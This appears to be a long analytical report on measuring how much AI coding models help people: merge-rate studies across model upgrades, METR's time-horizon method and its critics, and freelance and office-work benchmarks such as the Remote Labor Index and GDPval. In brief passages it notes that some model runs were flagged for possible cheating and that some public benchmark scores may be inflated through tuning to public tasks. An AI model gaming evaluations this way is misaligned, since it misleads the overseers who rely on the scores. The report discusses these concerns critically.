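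Much of the apparent difference in merge rates between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came from who chose each model and which projects they worked on. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8, the older model, and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank from 2.6 percentage points to 0.9 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

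### Five upgrades in the same year

Hua also looked at developers who moved to a new model when Anthropic released one, comparing their pull requests in the weeks before and after. The main analysis covers 15,442 pull requests and 1,208 developers who switched at one of five upgrades. SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark in the table, consists of software tasks. A model solves a task if its code passes the tests from the original fix.

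| Upgrade in 2026 | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro, in points | Developers who switched | Change in merge rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7, April | 10.9 | 115 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8, May | 4.9 | 113 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5, July | 10.0 | 404 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5, September | 10.7 | 458 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5, September | 18.1 | 118 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
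| All five | | 1,208 | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

These results do not show that the new models made things worse, because the merge rate of developers who did not switch fell by 0.7 points over the same weeks, and a fault in Claude Code affected its users just after the April release. There is no sign of an improvement either. The share of pull requests that failed at least one automated check changed by only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +2.0.

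For six upgrades, these five and one in February, Hua also counted each developer's merged pull requests per week. Developers who switched gained 2.4% relative to those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is perhaps the most useful number in the study, because a count can keep rising after the merge rate has reached its maximum. However, developers chose whether to switch, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give.

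The outage doesn't provide a reliable count of this kind. Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release and 5.0 during the suspension, so losing the model did not push them below their old pace. But over the three days when they first had it, they opened about 10 per developer per day, according to Hua's totals. Some of that jump is an artefact, because the group includes only developers who opened a pull request on one of those days, and all three were weekdays. People also experiment when a model is new. Still, the jump is a reason not to treat the similar figures before the release and during the suspension as proof that Fable 5 added nothing.

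### What starting to use an agent adds

Everyone in Hua's study already used Claude Code, so it can't measure the effect of adopting an agent. Microsoft researchers studied that effect when the company rolled out Claude Code and a similar GitHub tool in early 2026. According to Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), the researchers found that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and that the gain lasted four months.

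That is much more than the 2.4% from a typical upgrade, and above the top of its interval. The comparison doesn't support Pipeline Mag's inference that the benefit comes from adopting the way of working rather than from using a better model. Someone who starts using an agent in 2026 gets every earlier improvement to the model at once, while someone who upgrades gets only the latest. A gain of 2.4% at each of five releases would compound to almost 13%. The two studies also looked at different populations, one inside a single company and the other in public projects.

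### Whether the results conflict

METR's 1.8-fold speed-up and Hua's lack of any clear gain don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different pairs of models. METR compared Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, which scored 53.4% and 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a gap of about 27 points. Hua's outage involved Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2%. That gap is about 11 points, which is also the average for the five upgrades. If each extra point multiplied working speed by the same amount, a 1.8-fold speed-up over 27 points would mean a speed-up of about 1.27-fold over 11.

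An engineer who spends 40% of her week coding, and does that part 1.27 times as fast, can get through about 9% more work. Even if she puts all the time she saves into more pull requests, the increase falls within Hua's interval for weekly merged pull requests, which extends to 10%. The interval does rule out the 27% increase she would get if she did nothing but code. There is no good evidence that benchmark points convert into speed this neatly, so the calculation shows only that METR's result, taken at face value, doesn't predict a dramatic rise in merged work after a single release.

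The two studies also measured different things. If the engineer fixes the midnight booking fault in 30 minutes instead of 50, she still has one merged pull request. Her weekly count rises only if she spends the saved time on more pull requests, and she may instead plan next month's work or go home earlier. Much of what people ask agents to do never becomes a pull request. In 4,782 agent sessions analyzed by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, building features and fixing bugs made up less than half of the work, according to Pipeline Mag. The rest included answering questions, planning and review.

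The merge rate had little room to rise. Before the upgrades, developers who switched were already getting about 95% of their pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 5 points. Some of the remaining 5% were presumably changes that someone tried and decided against, which no model would have gotten merged. Hua checked whether this limit was hiding a gain by looking only at developers with at least one unmerged pull request, and found no gain. But the interval for that group runs from −6.9 to +4.3 points, which is too wide to rule out a gain or a loss.

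Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. The length of their task descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share of tasks that were new features barely changed after the upgrades, so there is no sign that people moved to harder work. METR's task was different because a script can nearly always be made a little faster, so a better model has room to do more.

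Some users describe the same pattern. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2026), called Fable "incredible" but so expensive that people began dividing their work between models, since Opus was good enough for most of their code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly expects the November version to be no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but worth using for hard, complex or long tasks. These are opinions rather than measurements, and both concern months after the outage, but they suggest why the average pull request would be a poor place to look for the difference.

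The outage gave developers little time to change their habits. They had Fable 5 for three days, lost it, and used it for only about a quarter of their pull requests in the two weeks after it came back. Engineers need longer than that to discover which jobs they can now hand over, especially if they revise their opinion of a model too slowly, as participants did in the laboratory study by Biswas and colleagues. The upgrade analysis has the same weakness, because it covers only the first week with each new model.

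Waiting for colleagues to review the work explains much less. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the outage study, authors did 95% of the merging themselves, and 90% of the requests had no approval from another account. The typical pull request was open for under half an hour. Few of these developers were waiting for a reviewer, though review may well be the bottleneck in companies that require a colleague's approval.

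Self-merging weakens the measure because a merge shows only that the author considered the work finished. If engineers merged a careful fix from Fable 5 and a careless one from Opus 4.8 with equal confidence, the result would match Hua's. Reverts could reveal the difference, but developers formally reverted only 0.3% of merged pull requests with either model, and they probably fix most faults with another change.

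Hua concludes that benchmark gains did not translate into more finished work. This describes the merge rates fairly but is too strong a claim about how much the newer models helped, because the study could not observe working time, code quality or tasks that nobody attempted. A single model release most likely adds little to routine changes that already succeed and considerably more to a hard task with a clear score.

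### A trial that would separate the explanations

A better test would give the same developers several models and measure both time and finished work. For example, each developer could list her own tasks in advance, as in METR's earlier trials, and a computer could assign each task to Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. She would also do tasks the researchers set, including ones that Opus 4.8 fails when working alone and at least one open-ended optimisation problem. The researchers would record her active time for six weeks or more, and reviewers who didn't know which model she had used would judge the results.

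| Possible explanation | What the trial would find if it were right |
|---|---|
| METR's models were further apart | On the same tasks, Fable 5 saves much more time over Opus 4.6 than over Opus 4.8 |
| Developers keep to tasks the older model can do | Fable 5 helps on the hard set tasks but hardly at all on the developers' own |
| Counts of merged work miss the time saved | Developers' own tasks take less time, but they finish no more of them per week |
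| Authors merge good and bad work alike | Merge rates are equal, but reviewers prefer the work done with Fable 5 |
| People need longer to learn what to hand over | Fable 5's advantage grows from week to week |
| Review holds work back | Finished changes pile up in projects that need a colleague's approval |

Two of these would need a slightly different design. If a computer assigns a model to each task, a developer uses both models in the same week, so the researchers can't credit her weekly output to either one. To compare weekly output, and to see whether developers learn to hand over harder work, the researchers would have to let some developers keep one model throughout.

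Running each model alone on the set tasks would show what the person adds and whether that contribution shrinks with the newer model. The theory of teams predicts that it will shrink if the person's judgement stays the same.

Such a trial would have to be large if it relied on merge rates. Hua calculates that detecting a 3-percentage-point change in the merge rate at a single upgrade would take 650 to 1,500 developers who switched. A trial that measured working time should need fewer people, because working time has no ceiling and researchers can compare each developer with herself.

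Developers might still hold back a difficult task until they could use Fable 5 on it, which is a milder form of the problem that spoiled METR's second trial. Researchers could measure that reluctance by letting people choose between using the latest model and accepting more money to do without it, as *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests. If an engineer would go back to Opus 4.8 for $10 on an ordinary bug fix but wanted $300 on a week-long optimisation job, her prices would show where she thinks the newer model matters, including on work she would otherwise have left out of the trial.

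## Tests of how long a task a model can finish alone

To measure what a person adds to a team, researchers also need to know what the model can do alone. METR measures this with the **time horizon**, which is always given with a success rate. If a model has an 8-hour horizon at 50%, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours. The model may need far less time than that, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

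### From timed people to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They get the same instructions and generally the same tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

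A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task for errors.

A computer can score every task. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin breaks the original suite of 170 tasks into 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 AI research tasks that take at least 8 hours. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as tracking down a fault where each fix reveals another problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

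METR then gives the model its tools, adjusts the setup on a separate group of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the suite. Software flags runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review the flagged runs.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(s × log₂(t/h))).

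Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and s is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 8 hours and s is 0.7. Each doubling of task length then roughly halves the odds of success. The odds are even at 8 hours, 2 to 1 at 4 hours and 4 to 1 at 2 hours, so the 80% horizon is about 2 hours. The task length must be halved more than six times to reach odds of 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is about 5 minutes.

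| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 16% |

Real curves can be flatter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Their ratio is 5.5 instead of 4, which implies a slope of about 0.56. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute.

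METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could determine the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a scoring error, even a perfect model succeeds only 99% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time on some kind of task would take about 300 independent runs without a failure. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same, but this is an extrapolation.

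### How the horizon grew until the tasks ran out

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it revised its suite of test tasks. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total to 228. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these five.

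| Model | Original 50% horizon, in minutes | Version 1.1, in minutes (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 (32 to 106) |
| OpenAI o3 | 94 | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170 to 729) |

The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, it fell from 109 to 89. The new tasks made older models look weaker and newer ones stronger, so some of the acceleration came from the choice of tasks. But progress since 2023 was faster than the seven-month trend with either set of tasks.

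The tests were already weakest for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people 8 hours or more, and METR had human times for just 5 of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this affected the estimate for Opus 4.6. METR, where Cotra works, estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March she considered that much too low.

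On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To see why, suppose all 31 long tasks take people 16 hours and the logistic curve has a slope of 0.7. A model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 22 of them, and a model with an 80-hour horizon about 26. The two models would differ by only about four tasks, most of them with estimated lengths, so one or two scoring errors could hide the doubling.

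A month later, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose the wrong measures of success and information to focus on. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

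Some agents had by then completed well-specified projects far longer than any task in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* mentions a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run) and the conversion of a large game. Each would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. Epoch AI's benchmark MirrorCode is meant to test models on software projects of this size.

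This may be partly because a compiler is unusually easy to specify and check for its size. A model can run thousands of small programs through it and see which ones fail. By contrast, few companies could write down everything a new booking system should do before building it. Success on a compiler that would take a person two months is good evidence that a model can build similar compilers, but much weaker evidence that it can finish other two-month projects.

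### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's revised measurements on 20 November 2026. They added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

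On tasks that a computer can check, the horizon kept growing exponentially. Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). This is third-hand, but it fits the earlier figures reasonably well. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. A year later, the horizon would be about 19 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 37 hours if every 131 days, and 92 hours if every 89 days.

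The models did much worse on judgement. In one task, they designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A task on which every model scores zero shows that the models lack something, but it can't be used to rank them or to tell whether the newest one came close.

Longer tasks are also expensive to time. According to Witkin, METR paid the people it timed $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. At those rates, timing three people on one 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000, and some of them might fail and leave no usable time. Asking experts to estimate the time is cheaper, but the horizon then depends on how well they can guess the length of work that nobody has done. Open-ended tasks also require someone qualified to read and judge every result.

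Partly for these reasons, METR now relies on more than its own tests. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it drew mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. Another was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

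METR (2026) used a similar approach to conclude that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, although it thought full automation of AI research unlikely. This evidence covers far more than 38 software tasks could, but it is less independent because Anthropic supplied much of the information and could edit the summary before METR approved it.

### Clean tasks and messy work

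Most criticism of METR's chart concerns generalizing from its tasks to ordinary work. Witkin lists differences that METR had already pointed out. In METR's tasks, nobody else is working on the same system, nothing changes unless the model changes it, resources are seldom scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. METR scored its original tasks for such "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about current models, but the gap between clean and messy tasks may well remain.

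METR accepts much of this. It says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do 8 hours of a professional's job. In follow-up research, it found that agents succeeded substantially less often when reviewers judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically, because automatic scoring can pass code that a colleague would send back.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam converts the models' scores on a general capabilities index into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

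These ratios are rough, because METR did not measure the horizons Naam uses and the conversion extends into the range where METR considers its estimates unreliable. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of real requests failed because the instructions were vague or the agent lacked access to a file, the model with an 8-hour 50% horizon would see that horizon fall only to about 5.6 hours, but its 80% horizon would fall from 2 hours to about 30 minutes. Such failures would explain only a fourfold gap, though, and Naam's is more than 30-fold. Current models' horizons are probably much shorter on real research work than on METR's tasks, but nobody has measured the difference well.

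METR examined nine benchmarks in areas including mathematics, robotics, self-driving and computer use, and found that horizons also differ greatly between fields, though they are growing at roughly similar rates. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A model that can finish software tasks that take a working week therefore can't be assumed to finish tasks of that length in another field, such as robotics.

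### Whether the human times are right

Witkin's most serious objection is that METR timed too few people and that they were too slow. The original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 of its tasks, about three per task. METR recruited many of the people through its staff's professional contacts. On short tasks in a sample of recordings, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On some issues from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the people it had hired.

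That ratio probably doesn't apply everywhere, since METR designs most of its tasks to need little background, while fixing a company's own code needs a lot. If it did, an "8-hour" task would take someone who knew the code between 27 and 96 minutes. METR replies that its times are for a new hire or a freelancer, not an experienced member of a project. That definition is fair, but people who quote a horizon usually leave it out.

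Witkin also objects that paying people by the hour rewards them for working slowly, but this worry seems overstated. Suppose someone earns $75 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average. Under METR's bonus scheme, she gets another $150 for succeeding and $300 more if she is the fastest. Working an extra hour earns her $75 but may lose her the $300, and she could have spent that hour on another paid task.

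Other errors make the horizons too short. METR ignores failed human attempts, so a task that one person finished in three hours and two others never finished counts as a three-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. But every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

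This makes sense, because halving every human time would halve every horizon and leave the growth rate unchanged. The trend would change only if the errors differed between short and long tasks. Witkin argues that they do, since specialists would probably save more time on the long ones. The horizon doubled about 6.5 times between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. If the long tasks took a quarter of the recorded time and the short times were right, it would have doubled only 4.5 times, and the doubling time would be about 44% longer. METR may also have assigned its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

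Witkin also warns that models may have been trained on the answers. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's suite have public solutions. This could inflate the horizons, and it would also inflate their growth if newer models had memorised more of the solutions.

Even if human task times were measured perfectly, equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This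 probably made some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet easier, but it did not affect the growth since then, because those horizons were already beyond that range.

The chart is good evidence of fast progress on well-specified software tasks, but poor evidence of the exact length of job a model can take over. Its errors make a statement such as "this model can do 12 hours of work" very uncertain, though it is hard to see how they could produce a rise from a few minutes to many hours in three years. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the chart and that METR cannot salvage it.

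### Comparing models with people's own success rates

A fixed success rate of 50% may also be the wrong standard, since people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours at a fixed 50%. Over the same period, the task length measured against people doubled every 1.9 months, while the length at a fixed 50% doubled every 6.8 months.

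The faster growth comes from how the two curves cross. Suppose people succeed half the time on 2-hour tasks, and their success rate falls more slowly than the model's as tasks get longer, with a slope of 0.4. These numbers are close to the curve for the people METR timed. The model with an 8-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7 is then more reliable than people on tasks of up to about 51 hours, where both succeed about 13% of the time. If a new release keeps the 8-hour horizon but has a slope of 0.5, the crossing point moves to about 2,000 hours, where both succeed less than 2% of the time. Once the slopes are equal, the curves never cross, and the horizon defined by the crossing point becomes infinite.

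The data don't determine the slope precisely, and a small change in it can move an estimate from a week to a year. METR has also played down its human success rates because it did not give people enough incentive to finish long tasks. The curve implies that these people would succeed on only 3% of month-long tasks, but professionals routinely complete month-long projects when they have colleagues to ask and a salary that depends on finishing. The post describes the people tested as a weak standard. Comparing models with people is the right approach, but the people need a good reason to persist.

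### Why a horizon is not a delegation boundary

A model's horizon gives its chance of success, which is only one of the quantities in the rule for when delegation is worthwhile. For an engineer who catches every failure and spends a quarter of a task's time specifying and checking, a model with an 8-hour horizon is worth using on tasks of up to about 24 hours. If a missed failure would be so harmful that she needs a 96% success rate, the limit for the same model is about 20 minutes.

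The time horizon is based on how long a task would take an outsider. An engineer who knows the booking system might do an "8-hour" task in one hour, and would save no time by using a model if explaining the task and checking the result also took an hour.

An average success rate doesn't show which tasks a model will fail. METR found that, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who has learned which tasks the model reliably completes can hand those over with some confidence, even though its overall success rate is close to 50%. Without that knowledge, the engineer may waste hours on tasks the model can't do.

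METR's tests also exclude any help a person might give during a task. Mythos 5's failures included misread instructions and a poor choice of what to measure, and an engineer who checked in after the first hour might correct either in a few minutes. With that help, a team could finish projects well beyond the model's horizon. Finding out how far beyond would require timing such teams, because two models with the same horizon could differ greatly in how easily a person can spot and correct their mistakes.

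## Tests on real work judged by professional standards

METR can easily score a long software task when a program can check the result, but much professional work can't be checked this way. Suppose the ticket company wants a new refunds page. An automatic test can confirm that the money reaches the customer, but not that someone rushing for another train will understand the page. Researchers test models on this kind of work by giving them tasks from actual jobs and asking people who know the job whether the results are good enough.

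Attempts to automate the judging have gone badly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opened the files a model had produced and decided whether a client would accept them. Its developers tuned it on four older models until it passed about 3% of their work, the same share as human judges. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help to track progress. But a company that relied on it would accept two to three times as much work as its clients would.

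In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice these flaws, and today's agents are weak at using 3D software.

### Freelance projects

The bathroom comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). The index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, mostly in visual and audio fields such as animation, architecture and product design. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $600. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and count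 it as a success if a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in the original study, and Opus 4.6 had raised the record to about 4% by February 2026. In mid-2026, Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The US export-control order interrupted its test, and the first published figure, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026). Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

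Some of the improvement came from giving the agents more resources. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until the second agent accepted it. Its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. However, Brand and Burnham note that Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the developers had extended the time limit and added software, so those two changes probably don't explain most of the later rise.

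At a success rate of 15.8%, trying the model first is rarely worthwhile. A client who hires a freelancer only when the model fails saves $600 on 15.8% of projects, or about $95 per attempt. The model's fee and the client's time reviewing its work would have to cost less than that. A client who can tell beforehand which projects the model will do well would save much more per attempt.

### GDPval and the cost of trying a model first

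GDPval covers a wider range of office work than the Remote Labor Index. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. The 1,320 tasks take people about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a customer. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

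In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best model won or tied just under half of its comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied another 14%.

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. Newer models score higher on these, but the scores may overstate their ability. Mercor has tested models on both the public tasks and an extended set of its own.

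| Model | Score on the public tasks | Score on Mercor's extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 lost 13 points on Mercor's tasks and Gemini lost 27, and the model with the lowest public score came first. If Mercor's tasks were simply harder, we would expect all the models to lose roughly the same amount, so it is plausible that some developers tuned their models to the public tasks or to very similar ones.

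Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time and money an expert would save by trying a model first and redoing the failures. Their calculation is the delegation rule for someone who catches every failure, with no time counted for writing the instructions. With a single attempt, the expected time is

review time + (1 − w) × time to do the job unaided,

where w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. For the cost, one multiplies the hours by the expert's wage and adds the model's fee.

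Suppose the job takes seven hours and the review takes an hour and three-quarters. If w is 48%, close to the best early result, the expert needs 5.4 hours on average and is 1.3 times as fast. If w is 74%, she needs 3.6 hours and is almost twice as fast. Comparing the model's running time, which may be only minutes, with the expert's seven hours would give a far larger and misleading speed-up.

Using the rate of wins and ties for w introduces errors in both directions. Work that loses to an experienced professional's may still be good enough, or need only half an hour of correction. But GDPval's graders had a professional's version beside the model's, which makes omissions easier to see. An expert who uses a model to avoid doing the job herself has no such version.

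### Gains that spread across tasks

A time horizon is most useful when longer tasks are harder for models. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tested whether they are in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They used more than 3,000 tasks from the O\*NET database, keeping only those that involved text and on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save people at least 10% of their time. More than 40 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, then attempted the tasks.

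People with experience of each job gave more than 17,000 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, of how a manager would see the result. A 1 meant starting again from scratch, while a 7 meant that the work was just about sufficient without any edits. Counting ratings of 7 or more as success, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, as METR does:

log-odds of success = 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(task length in minutes).

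This curve is much flatter than is typical for METR's software tasks. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on tasks of one length succeeds about 52% of the time on tasks ten times as long. With the slopes typical of METR's tasks, its success rate would fall to less than 20%.

Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length, more like a rising tide than what they call a crashing wave. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the best models' success rate rose from about 50% in spring 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a new release changes most for tasks near the model's horizon, and people who do those tasks have little warning. For example, if an 8-hour horizon grows to 32 hours, success on 16-hour tasks might jump from 33% to 67%, while success on 15-minute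 tasks rises only from 97% to 99%.

A model's horizon can also grow quickly while its success rate makes fairly modest progress. On the MIT curve, raising a model's success rate from 50% to 58% multiplies its 50% horizon by ten. In the same data, the horizon doubles every 3.8 months, while the success rate rises by 8 to 11 percentage points a year. Workers would notice the rise in success rate much more than the growth in horizon.

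Some of the flatness may come from the method. The raters estimated how long each task would take, and mistakes in those estimates mix long tasks with short ones, which flattens the curve. Inconsistent ratings would also flatten it. Differences between occupations don't seem to be responsible, since controlling for them left the slope about the same.

The Center for AI Safety reports that success on its Remote Labor Index also did not fall as projects got longer, which gives the finding some independent support. Agents still cannot transcribe music, which takes a professional little time, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

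These findings are compatible with METR's. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope depends on how many steps of a task rely on earlier ones. Tracking down a fault in the booking system takes a long chain of such steps, and one wrong inference can ruin the rest. A long report, by contrast, may just have more sections than a short one. Length is therefore a reasonable warning sign when an engineer hands over debugging, but a much weaker one when she hands over writing.

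### How good is good enough

The MIT ratings also show how much the range of tasks that can be delegated to AI depends on the quality standard, because the same people applied all the standards to the same work. A rating of 8 meant average quality without edits, and 9 meant superior quality. The percentages below come from the three fitted curves. They cover all the models tested, including small and old ones, so the best current models would do better.

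| Time a person needs | Sufficient without edits | At least average | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 57% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 52% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 45% | 24% |
| 40 hours | 51% | 40% | 21% |

The 50% horizon is about 55 hours when the work only has to be sufficient, and about two hours when it has to be of average quality. There is no 50% horizon for superior work, because the models succeed less than half the time even on one-minute tasks. These data could therefore support either the claim that AI can do a week's work or the claim that it can't be trusted with an afternoon's, depending on the quality required.

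The right standard depends on the job. The engineer's notes for a meeting need only be sufficient, but the company might want its refunds page to be better than average. All three standards count work that needs minor edits as a failure. That makes sense for delegation, but a draft that takes ten minutes to correct can still save several hours for an engineer working alongside the model.

A stricter standard requires the work to have no faults. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which models do projects that would span several weeks, using thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and other files. Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks.

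A model can score this low even if it usually meets each criterion. If it meets each of ten independent criteria 65% of the time, it will meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. At 90% per criterion, it would meet all ten 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. A company that accepts only faultless work may therefore see no progress while a model improves steadily on each criterion, and then find that it becomes usable within a few releases.

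### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI holds models to a similarly strict standard on its own staff's work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argued that complex benchmarks such as GDPval are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, instead gave models some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them.

Epoch expanded this into a regular test. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, research design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

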